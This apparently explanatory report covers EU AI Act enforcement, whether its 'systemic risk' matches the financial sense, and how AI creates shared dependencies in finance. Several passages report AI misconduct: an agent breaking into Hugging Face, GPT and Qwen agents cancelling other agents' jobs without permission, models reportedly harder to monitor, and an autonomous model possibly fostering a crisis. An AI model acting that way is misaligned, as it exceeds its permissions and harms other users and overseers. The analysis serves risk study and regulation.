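The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

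*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission, says that the AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions and may use its formal powers when those are not enough. The office held such discussions with providers during the first year.

#### The Digital Omnibus, the threshold and the list

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices and toys. The rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Its summary of the amendments mentions no change to the 10²⁵ threshold, which Hacker and colleagues said that year was already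 under scrutiny for revision.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, and AI systems integrated into very large platforms and search engines. The change matters for companies that provide both a model and a popular chatbot that runs on it.

Another amendment dealt with one of the harms that Hacker and colleagues thought the definition missed. From 2 December 2026 the act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth prohibited practice and gives "nudification" apps as an example. The ban applies regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. The EU thus acted against a widespread harm from ordinary models without classifying it as systemic.

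Under Article 52, the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's August announcement on enforcement named no models. The questions that the AI Office has since sent to companies are the best public clue to whose models are in the category.

#### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers with models in the systemic-risk category got additional questions about Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and were a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

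In October, Commission vice-president Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) adds that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

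The safety questions covered security, independent outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should work, because the models had become so hard to assess.

Several incidents that summer had made the questions urgent. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares reports that experts saw the break-in as an example of two dangers policymakers had long identified, loss of control and the use of models for cyber-attacks. Days later Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during security tests. An official said in a report carried by Euronext that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission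 about the incidents before they became public.

The Commission followed up in November by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission was still gathering information from the companies on 24 November, the date of the newsletter.

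In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to have the Commission use all its powers, from testing models to fining companies and removing models from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations.

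The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forty specialists might be enough to examine the records of about ten companies, but repeating the companies' tests on every new model would be much more work. The compute threshold also initially depends on self-reporting, because the provider counts the operations and tells the Commission when they pass 10²⁵.

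## Whether the AI Act's risks are systemic in the financial sense

Several critics argue that the AI Act uses the name of systemic risk for something else. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. In finance, a risk is systemic because of the connections between the parts of a system.
2. The AI Act attaches systemic risk to the capabilities of a single model.
3. The act therefore regulates severe risk under a borrowed name.

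The dispute matters in practice because the two kinds of risk need different remedies. Tests and safeguards can make a model less dangerous, but they do not give a hospital another model to switch to.

### Three versions of the criticism

Hacker and colleagues argue most directly that defining systemic risk by the advanced capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research in fields such as finance, which studied how components interact. They accept that a single model can create a systemic risk. They object that the act leaves too much out, because they would count a model's errors as systemic if hundreds of products for hiring, lending and content moderation ran on it, however advanced the model was.

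In *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act*, an essay for the website Truth on the Market, Stout (2024) worries that the act covers too much. Stout thinks its definition of systemic risk resembles the Hand formula for negligence more than the cascading failures of finance. Under the formula, which comes from the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a person is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the severity of that harm (L), or B < PL.

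Suppose a safeguard costs €1 million and would prevent an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €5 billion of harm. The expected harm is €5 million, so leaving out the safeguard is negligent, whether the €5 billion falls on one factory or passes through a chain of banks.

Stout's comparison is only half right, because the act defines risk as probability combined with severity, which corresponds to PL, but has no equivalent of B. Under Article 3(65), the cost of precautions has no bearing on whether a risk is systemic. Stout also acknowledges that courts apply the formula to one party in one case, while the act classifies whole categories of AI in advance and requires providers to look for the risks. The practical worry is that regulators could use such a broad category to hold back products without evidence of tangible harm.

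In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the act "institutionalises" uncertainty, making it a permanent part of the law. Financial crises are well documented and arise inside a system of institutions and markets. The harms people fear from AI are more speculative, and many would come from how a model interacts with the society around it. Carey thinks "systemic risk" in the act mostly stands in for what nobody yet knows about these models.

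Carey finds three problems with the act's approach. The act measures new models against the best existing ones, so its thresholds are always backward-looking. Companies help to decide which risks count, and may favour those they can measure. The science may also change after lawmakers have relied on it. Carey cites an EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets, which was meant to spare small fish. Scientists later questioned catching the large fish instead, because this left a poorer breeding stock.

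Carey still considers regulation essential, but overstates the contrast with finance in one respect, because UK and EU financial law also covers shocks from outside the financial system and its definitions are open-ended too. A more important difference is that in finance a public body decides what is systemic, whereas under the AI Act the provider makes the first assessment. A provider that follows the Code of Practice must include at least the four specified risks in that assessment.

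### Is systemic risk in finance about connections?

Trouble in finance usually becomes systemic because institutions are connected, but UK and EU law define systemic risk by what it threatens. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list its main sources as liquidity mismatches, common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutability and leverage. A supervisor can measure some of these, such as leverage and liquidity mismatches, from a single bank's accounts. A liquidity mismatch arises when a bank makes long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time.

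The critics could reply that these features are systemic only because of what they do to others. If a heavily indebted bank could fail and hurt only its owners, its debts would not be a systemic risk. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument to which system is at risk. Financial supervisors may study one bank at a time, but they have a particular system in mind. Article 3(65) does not identify one. The "Union market" comes closest, but on the broader reading it includes health, rights and society, which leaves little out.

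The criticism is therefore stronger if it concerns the lack of a system rather than the lack of contagion. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) made a related criticism of the provisional text, arguing that there was no common method for defining systemic risk and that the act's definitions were circular. They defined systemic risk by high-impact capabilities, and those capabilities by what the most advanced models could do.

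### Does the act look only at the model?

One reply to the critics is that Article 3(65) also requires connections, since the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. A fault in one model that reaches 500 products is a clear case of a common dependency.

However, this condition excludes very few models. General-purpose models are by definition ones that other companies can build into their products, so almost any model that the act could cover can pass a fault on to many of those products.

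The Code of Practice is better evidence that connections matter. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists possible sources of systemic risk, including the number of users, access to critical infrastructure and interactions with other AI systems. A provider following the code has to consider these only once its model is classified as posing systemic risk, and that classification depends mainly on the model's capabilities.

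Official views differ on how strict that entry condition is. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* accepts that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or "scaffolding", software that helps a model use tools and complete longer tasks.

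Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects that the act treats systemic risk as a technical property of models and so overlooks where organisations use them and who oversees that use, which help determine whether harm occurs. This is a largely fair description of how the act classifies models as posing systemic risk.

### Capability as an early warning

The best argument for starting with capabilities is that they can be observed before a model is released, when no organisations depend on it yet. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the category as covering capabilities that could have widespread effects "before any specific deployment".

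Dependence can also grow faster than regulators can respond. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and, as Kutterer notes, had more than 100 million users by January 2023. Safeguards may be harder to apply once a company has published a model for anyone to download, so a regulator that waited to see who relied on the model could be too late.

Capability is still an imperfect guide, and training computation measures it only roughly. According to Kutterer, negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations, a 100,000-fold range, which suggests that there was no obvious point at which models become dangerous. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

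The category can also miss a dangerous model, because the act's systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models. The code treats help with biological weapons as a systemic risk, but it is unclear whether a specialised biology model counts as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model trained on proteins, could qualify, and that a test of generality based on human language works against the purpose of the rules.

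A model's capability is thus a reasonable early sign of what somebody could do with it, but a poor sign of how many organisations will rely on it.

### Can lawmakers give the term a new meaning?

Lawmakers can define a term as they like, and a court would apply the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act whatever economists mean by systemic risk. The EU had already used the term in a new sense in the Digital Services Act. Kutterer observes that the AI Act follows the same structure as that law, with general duties for everyone and heavier ones for a few.

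The Commission also openly uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm. When enforcement began, Commission vice-president Virkkunen warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

So the act's use of "systemic risk" is not a legal mistake, but it could mislead people who know the term from finance. They might assume that somebody tracks which essential services depend on which models, but Article 55 does not expressly require this.

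### The code's four specified risks

Each of the code's four specified risks covers some events whose harm would spread and others whose harm would not. When harm spreads through organisations that rely on the model, they can limit it by switching to another. But harm carried by a disease or a flaw in shared software can continue even after everyone has stopped using the model.

**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** Suppose a model helps somebody make a poison that harms 1,000 people. The harm does not spread from the victims to anyone else. Now suppose the model helps somebody infect 100 people with a disease, and each patient infects 0.9 others on average. The expected total is 100 / (1 − 0.9), which is also 1,000. But halving the number of people each patient infects from the start would reduce that total to about 180, whereas there is no chain of poisonings to interrupt.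 A worse epidemic could fill the hospitals, and people with other illnesses would then die for lack of treatment.

Only the epidemic is systemic. It spreads through contact between people, so withdrawing the model after the first infections would not stop it. A provider's safeguards can prevent the shock, but public health authorities would have to control the contagion.

**Cyber offence.** A thief who uses a model to steal €50 million from one company causes a large loss, but it need not spread. The risk is systemic if the model finds a flaw in payment software that forty banks all depend on. All forty are exposed, including any that have never used AI, and none can fully protect itself until somebody repairs the software.

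Restricting access to a capable model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, can give defenders time to adapt. Mondaq reports claims that people with no formal security training could use Mythos to build effective attacks.

Loss of control over an AI agent may harm only one company, for example if the company cannot stop the agent from deleting its files. The damage can spread if the agent copies itself to other companies' computers, or if the same model begins to misbehave everywhere at once. In the second case, the obvious response is to shut the model down, but that causes further harm if hospitals and power companies cannot work without it.

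Soares presents the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as the kind of systemic risk the act was designed to address. In the financial sense, a break-in at one company is not systemic by itself, but one like this would be if the agent tampered with models that thousands of other developers download from the platform.

**Harmful manipulation.** If a chatbot persuades a million people to buy a useless product, the harm is widespread because they all use the same chatbot, but it may be no more than the sum of their small, separate losses. Elections are different because the result depends on everyone's votes together. If a candidate leads by 50,000 votes, persuading 24,000 of their supporters to switch to the runner-up doesn't change who wins, but persuading 26,000 does. False beliefs introduced by a chatbot can also spread from person to person.

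The table applies the three questions from the models of spreading losses.

| Event | Depends on links? | More than the direct losses? | Does separate protection fail? | What carries the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | No | Not usually | No | Nothing beyond the first exposure |
| Epidemic | Yes | Yes | Yes, in part | Contact between people |
| Theft from one company | No | No | No | Nothing |
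| Attack on shared payment software | Yes | Yes, if payments stop | Yes, until a repair exists | The software |
| One agent out of control in one company | No | Not usually | No | Nothing |
| The same model misbehaving everywhere | Yes | Yes, if users cannot switch | Yes, unless each user has a replacement | Dependence on the model |
| A million separate deceptions | Yes, through the chatbot | Little | No, if users can check its claims | Dependence on the model |
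| A manipulated election | Yes | Yes | Yes, since one careful voter cannot save the result | The chatbot, then other voters |

A register of the organisations that use a model would help with the sixth row, but it would give little warning of an epidemic or a flaw in payment software. The model's capabilities are a better warning of those, so the act's attention to capabilities makes sense. For harms that come from reliance on a model with ordinary abilities, the register would be the better warning.

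### The same hiring model at many employers

Suppose each of twenty employers wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, a qualified person who applies to all twenty can expect two wrongful rejections and has almost no chance of being rejected by all of them. If the employers all use one model that makes the same mistakes at each, the average is still two, but one qualified applicant in ten is rejected by all twenty. If those applicants mostly belong to one ethnic group, the shared model shuts part of that group out of jobs at all twenty employers.

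On the three questions, this looks much like the case of the hundred firms with one software supplier. The outcome depends on the shared model, and the harm exceeds the sum of separate rejections, because someone turned down by only two employers can still find a job. Each employer could test its own tool for bias but would not see that the same people were being rejected by the others.

It is harder to say whether large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the AI Act, because such a risk must also be specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether it is. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT families. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely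 and trust them more.

The point about wide use is a doubtful reading of the act. Wide use raises the total harm, but it is not a capability, and employers might adopt a cheap older model just as widely. The act's high-risk rules will cover hiring tools from December 2027, whatever model they use.

### A small model in the power grid

Carey points out that a model trained below the 10²⁵ threshold could still pose a systemic risk if companies built it into critical infrastructure, and that a model above the threshold might pose none.

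For example, fifteen regional electricity networks might use the same small model to forecast demand. A faulty update makes the model forecast too little demand, which leaves any network that installs it 10 units short of power. If only one network installs the update, the other fourteen can cover the gap by each sending it 1 spare unit. If all fifteen install it, they are 150 units short in total, and none has power to spare.

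The answer to all three questions is yes, unless the networks keep a second way of forecasting. The structure is close to systemic risk in finance, because the networks share a dependency that is hard to replace and the whole system may stop working. But this model, like the small one that misread invoices, is probably outside the act's category, because older and simpler models could make the same error.

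Carey also describes a gap between the rules for models and the rules for products built on them. The duties on systemic risk apply to providers of the most advanced models, while the provider of a product built on any model has heavy duties only if the product's use is high-risk. A product that helps to run an electricity network may well be high-risk, and its provider would then have to manage its dangers. But if the fifteen networks bought different products built on the same small model, each provider could manage its own product's dangers properly without discovering that the other products had the same weakness.

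### Which risks are systemic, and on which definition

The final column assumes that the most advanced models make the first four risks significantly worse than older models do. Without that increase, the reading of the act that Hacker and colleagues think prevails would exclude those four risks too.

| Risk | Large-scale? | Does harm pass along a chain? | Could a whole system stop working? | Systemic under the AI Act? |
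|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack on a crowd | Yes | No | Not usually | Yes |
| Engineered epidemic | Yes | Yes | Yes, starting with health care | Yes |
| Attack on shared payment software | Yes, if the outage lasts | Possibly, through missed payments | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulated national election | Yes | Possibly, between voters | Yes, if people cannot trust the result | Yes |
| One biased model at many employers | Yes | No | Arguable | Disputed |
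| Faulty small model in many power networks | Yes, if the blackout is long | Not at first | Yes | Probably not |

The epidemic is both large-scale and systemic on any of these definitions. The chemical attack fits the critics' argument best, because it can kill many people without threatening a wider system. The risk of such an attack is a good reason to restrict what a model will help with, but in financial terms it is large-scale rather than systemic.

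Whether the risk to the power networks is systemic depends on which definition from finance one uses. Kaufman's definition requires a series of losses along a chain, so it excludes one faulty update that hits all fifteen networks directly. Kaufman and Scott's definition requires only that an entire system could break down, so it covers this case because the electricity supply could. Under section 9C, the blackout would be systemic only if it also threatened the financial system, for example by stopping payments for several days.

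It is hard to decide what would count as a breakdown in the case of the biased hiring model. Employers still fill their vacancies and most applicants still find work, but the people whom every employer rejects are shut out of the labour market entirely. Hacker and colleagues would call that systemic because the harm is collective and hard to reverse. A financial regulator looking for the failure of a whole system, or a significant part of it, would first have to decide how many people must be shut out for the harm to qualify.

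## How AI creates shared dependencies

AI can create shared dependencies in four ways. Many firms may rely on one model or provider. Models from rival companies may make the same mistakes. AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as placing orders or moving money, may all respond to an event at once. And AI may find flaws in widely used software faster than suppliers can fix them.

Some of the evidence comes from surveys and tests, which measure what particular firms or models have done, and some comes from simulations, which show how agents behave under rules researchers chose. Much of what financial authorities have published consists of scenarios, which describe how trouble could unfold without giving its probability.

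### Many firms, one provider

The Bank of England and the FCA regularly survey UK financial firms about AI. The table compares the results in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) with the October 2026 results reported in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
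| AI systems that come from third parties | About 33% | 39% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share of reported providers | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers' share of reported providers | 44% | 54% |

Part of the increase may reflect changes to the survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed, and that only 105 of the 196 firms completed the full survey. The results describe the firms that responded, not the whole sector.

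The shares are also a rough guide to risk, because a tool for drafting emails counts the same as one that checks payments for fraud. More worryingly, third parties supply 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rate as highly material. Firms described many of their cloud providers as critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found in a worldwide survey that 76 per cent of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57 per cent from Google, 35 per cent from Anthropic and 15 per cent from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those figures add up to 183 per cent, so the average firm used nearly two of the four providers. A second provider is a safeguard only if it can take over the first one's work. A bank that uses one company's model to answer customers and another's to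 write software depends on both and may have no backup for either. Both models may also run in the same cloud, since the three largest cloud providers serve more than 80 per cent of the firms surveyed.

These surveys show that firms' suppliers overlap a good deal, but they do not measure what would happen if one supplier stopped for a day. Operations and IT account for about 31 per cent of the AI systems in the UK survey, and much of that work could probably wait that long.

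### Different models, the same mistakes

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would.

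Suppose that loan officers at each of three banks wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound small businesses, and that the banks' mistakes are unrelated. With a new model, each bank would wrongly refuse only 8 per cent, so all three buy it. But the model makes the same mistakes at every bank, so the share of sound businesses that all three refuse rises from 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) to 8 per cent. As with the employers that shared a hiring model, no bank would see the problem in its own records.

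Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have argued that monoculture can benefit job applicants on average, because employers hire about as many people as before and applicants who get offers have more choice. The argument is weaker for lending, since a bank that wrongly refuses one business does not have to lend the money to another.

If different models made unrelated mistakes, firms could avoid monoculture by buying from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

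| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

A firm might accept an answer only when two models agree. When both models are wrong, this check would miss the mistake 60% of the time instead of 33%, based on HELM's figures. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted particular jobs, with errors measured against people's ratings.

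Two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on their mistakes about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even with different companies and architectures. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a firm will be less able to catch the remaining ones by asking a second model.

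How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measurement depends on how the researcher defines independence and on which models and questions the researcher includes. For example, if a question has three wrong answers, 60 per cent of people who get it wrong might choose one of them and 20 per cent each of the others. Two unrelated people who both get it wrong would then choose the same answer 44 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²), so the baseline of 33 per cent, which assumes the wrong answers are equally likely, would be too low. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, because two models that both gave the correct answer would count as sharing an error.

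Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with up to twenty employers, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its method ranked highest. If twenty employers chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. If all the employers shared one model, 75 per cent would get none, because they would all interview the same people for the same job.

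Using different models therefore helps a great deal in this simulation, though less than independent decisions would. Some of the 20 per cent may have been poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected.

Copies of one model add even less variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model took part in a simulated market for betting on the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between two agents' errors, ρ, was about 0.68 on average. With *N* agents, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

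*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

The market of ten agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, and a single agent was right 70.2 per cent of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the other nine agents added no measurable accuracy. A trader who treated the market's price as the combined view of ten forecasters would have been relying on little more than one forecaster's view.

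### Agents that respond to one another

When agents can act, similar errors can become *herding*, in which many participants do the same thing at the same time. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June 2026 that trading agents could cause a market meltdown. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), the danger is that the agents would all respond in the same way to the same signal. This could happen even if each agent behaved rationally.

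The speed of AI agents could matter as much as their similarity. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the FPC's concern that agents acting for savers and investors could move deposits so fast that banks and regulators would have little time to respond. Suppose a bank has £1 billion in cash and can raise another £1 billion a day by selling assets. If worried savers withdraw £5 billion evenly over five days, the bank can pay them all, but if their agents withdraw the same amount in one morning, it is £4 billion short. Asking a person to approve every action would slow the agents down, but Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) quotes Breeden as saying this is unlikely to be realistic.

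The Bank of England is still studying how real AI models would behave in a market. In Project Logos, which it runs with the BIS Innovation Hub, language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) described herding as the focus of the Bank's tests. For now, some of the most useful experiments come from outside finance.

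*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how herding can be invisible in the totals. Each of nine agents in a group could send a request to A, send one to B, or wait. The group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. The researchers ran 24 groups, or 216 agents in all. Giving each agent in a group a different random number hardly changed the total number of requests to A, which went from 160 to 158, but the choices within each group were more mixed, and nine groups finished every job.

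The total can mislead. If eighteen groups send all their requests to A and six send all of theirs to B, three-quarters of the requests go to A. That is about the right proportion, but no group finishes its jobs. Similarly, a regulator who saw only a market's total purchases and sales could miss that all the agents in one part of it were selling.

#### One agent each, or one for everybody

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when people send separate agents to compete for something they share. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five recent models. In each scenario, they compared a single agent serving everybody with a team of agents, one per person, that could exchange messages.

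The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a percentage of the maximum possible value. The third shows how often the agents both booked an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who was moved to make room.

| What the agents shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
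|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Machines for testing software before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals or places to stay. The single agent met one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

With the shared computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without permission, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an agent could harm another user while improving the overall result.

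In the clinic, patients' details sometimes arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but nobody had acted on them.

These results, measured in artificial settings, support the narrow conclusion that agents each serving one person can produce a poor outcome for the group even without an attack or a technical failure. They don't show that agents would cause a financial crash. Many of the teams failed by doing too little, whereas a market panic involves too many people acting at once.

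Fairly simple changes also reduced the failures. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value let teams of four and eight outperform the single agent. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. But a clinic can give every agent the same instructions, while competing investment funds have no common manager to do this, and an agreement among them about when to sell could be illegal.

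### More flaws than suppliers can fix

Banks and their suppliers build on many of the same pieces of open-source software, which anybody may use and which volunteers often maintain. AI now finds flaws in this software very quickly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 collected several examples:

- By 22 May, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. It had reported 1,596 of them, about 7 per cent, to the people who maintain 281 projects.
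- Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times the normal number.
- The security company Palo Alto Networks listed 26 vulnerabilities in its May update, when it usually lists fewer than five. AI models had found most of them.

Finding a flaw before a criminal does helps, but someone still has to confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix, and every user has to install it. Each change can also break something. Suppose one software update in a thousand causes an outage. A firm that installs 50 updates a year has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one outage from them. If it has to install 1,000, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. When the faulty update comes from a shared supplier, all the supplier's clients may have outages at the same time, as CrowdStrike's customers did in 2024.

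Attackers can use the same models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that the newest models could carry out multi-step attacks on small simulated company networks. On one difficult task, working out how a piece of software functions without its source code, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the tests did not establish that a model could get into a well-defended bank unnoticed.

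### From four channels to three scenarios

In its first full analysis of AI, published by the Bank of England in April 2025, the FPC identified four ways AI could threaten financial stability: through banks' and insurers' core decisions, trading, reliance on outside AI providers, and cyber-attacks.

The paper's example for core decisions was a hidden weakness in a model or data library that many lenders use. Suppose ten banks each lend £10 billion using the same model, which predicts losses of 2 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent. Together they lose £3 billion more than they planned for in the same downturn. If they had used separate models with unrelated errors, some would probably have overestimated the risk and lent less. The FPC compared this with the years before 2008, when lenders collectively underpriced risk.

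The FPC was concerned that firms using similar models to trade would hold similar positions and sell them at the same time. A more autonomous model might learn that it makes more money in a crisis, and act to make a crisis more likely. But the committee noted that AI could help firms manage their risks and so avoid forced sales, and that more personalised investment advice might make investors' portfolios less alike.

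It imagined an outage of one or more widely used models from outside providers that left many firms unable to make urgent payments. It planned to monitor these risks through surveys, supervisors' reports and a new AI Consortium, in which public authorities and companies would share what they know.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, December 2025), a report for the ESRB's scientific committee, ranks eleven features of AI by how much they could worsen systemic risk. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by the concentration of providers and the similarity of models. Speed is fifth and malicious use seventh. The ranking is based on the authors' judgement, and they acknowledge that AI's implications for systemic risk remain poorly understood.

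The ESRB report also went further beyond finance than the FPC had. For example, if an AI system that runs an electricity grid or telephone network failed, it could stop digital payments and trading. The report also suggested that people who trust an AI system might suddenly abandon it after finding a flaw, because they could not judge how serious the flaw was. Bank runs can spread in the same way.

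#### The finding of March 2026

The FPC then checked its four channels against evidence of what firms were doing. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found "little evidence" that the financial system had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. Few firms seemed to use it for core decisions about lending, insurance or trading. One of the main reasons was that firms found advanced AI too hard to interpret and predict, and judged that its risks in important work outweighed the gains.

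The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, as models improved and that calculation changed. It might change for many firms at about the same time, since they would all be considering the same new models. The FPC also warned that firms deciding whether to use agents might ignore some of the harm to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements.

#### The scenarios of July 2026

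By July the Bank considered cyber risk the most immediate concern from the newest models. Its severity would depend on how much further the models improved, how soon criminals got access to them and how quickly firms adapted. The FPC combined these factors into three scenarios.

| | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Gain little new ability | Gain ability, but cannot reliably break into well-defended targets | Gain powerful tools quickly |
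| Defenders | Adapt in time | Large firms adapt, but smaller firms and suppliers do so unevenly | Adapt too slowly |
| Firms' backlog of unfixed flaws | Broadly stable | Does not rise rapidly | Rises sharply |
| Main danger | Constant updates, and reliance on a few AI companies for security | Shared suppliers, software and infrastructure | The same flaws exploited at many firms at once |

In the middle scenario, systemic risk comes less from firms' own backlogs of flaws than from "correlated disruption through common dependencies". A bank could fix all its own systems and still lose a service because a small supplier had not fixed its own. A supplier that shut down as a precaution would also cut off its clients, even if no attack succeeded. Disruption could also come from energy or telecoms companies, which financial supervisors do not oversee.

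This scenario has much the same structure as the hundred firms with one software supplier. It adds a reason to look beyond the largest suppliers: they are the most likely to have the money and staff to keep up with repairs, while a small company that maintains one component for many of them may have neither.

The FPC didn't say how likely each of the three scenarios was, so we can't infer that the middle one is the most likely. We can use them to identify which facts would move the system towards one or another. For instance, models that anybody can download and run may be only four to eight months behind the best restricted ones, so limiting access to the best models gives defenders some time but doesn't remove the threat. Firms would have to install more updates in all three scenarios, and the Bank expected the extra updates alone to cause more errors.

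### What had changed by November 2026

Later records did not overturn the March 2026 finding. According to the July report, trading firms used more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, writing software and other lower-risk work. In November, the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter.

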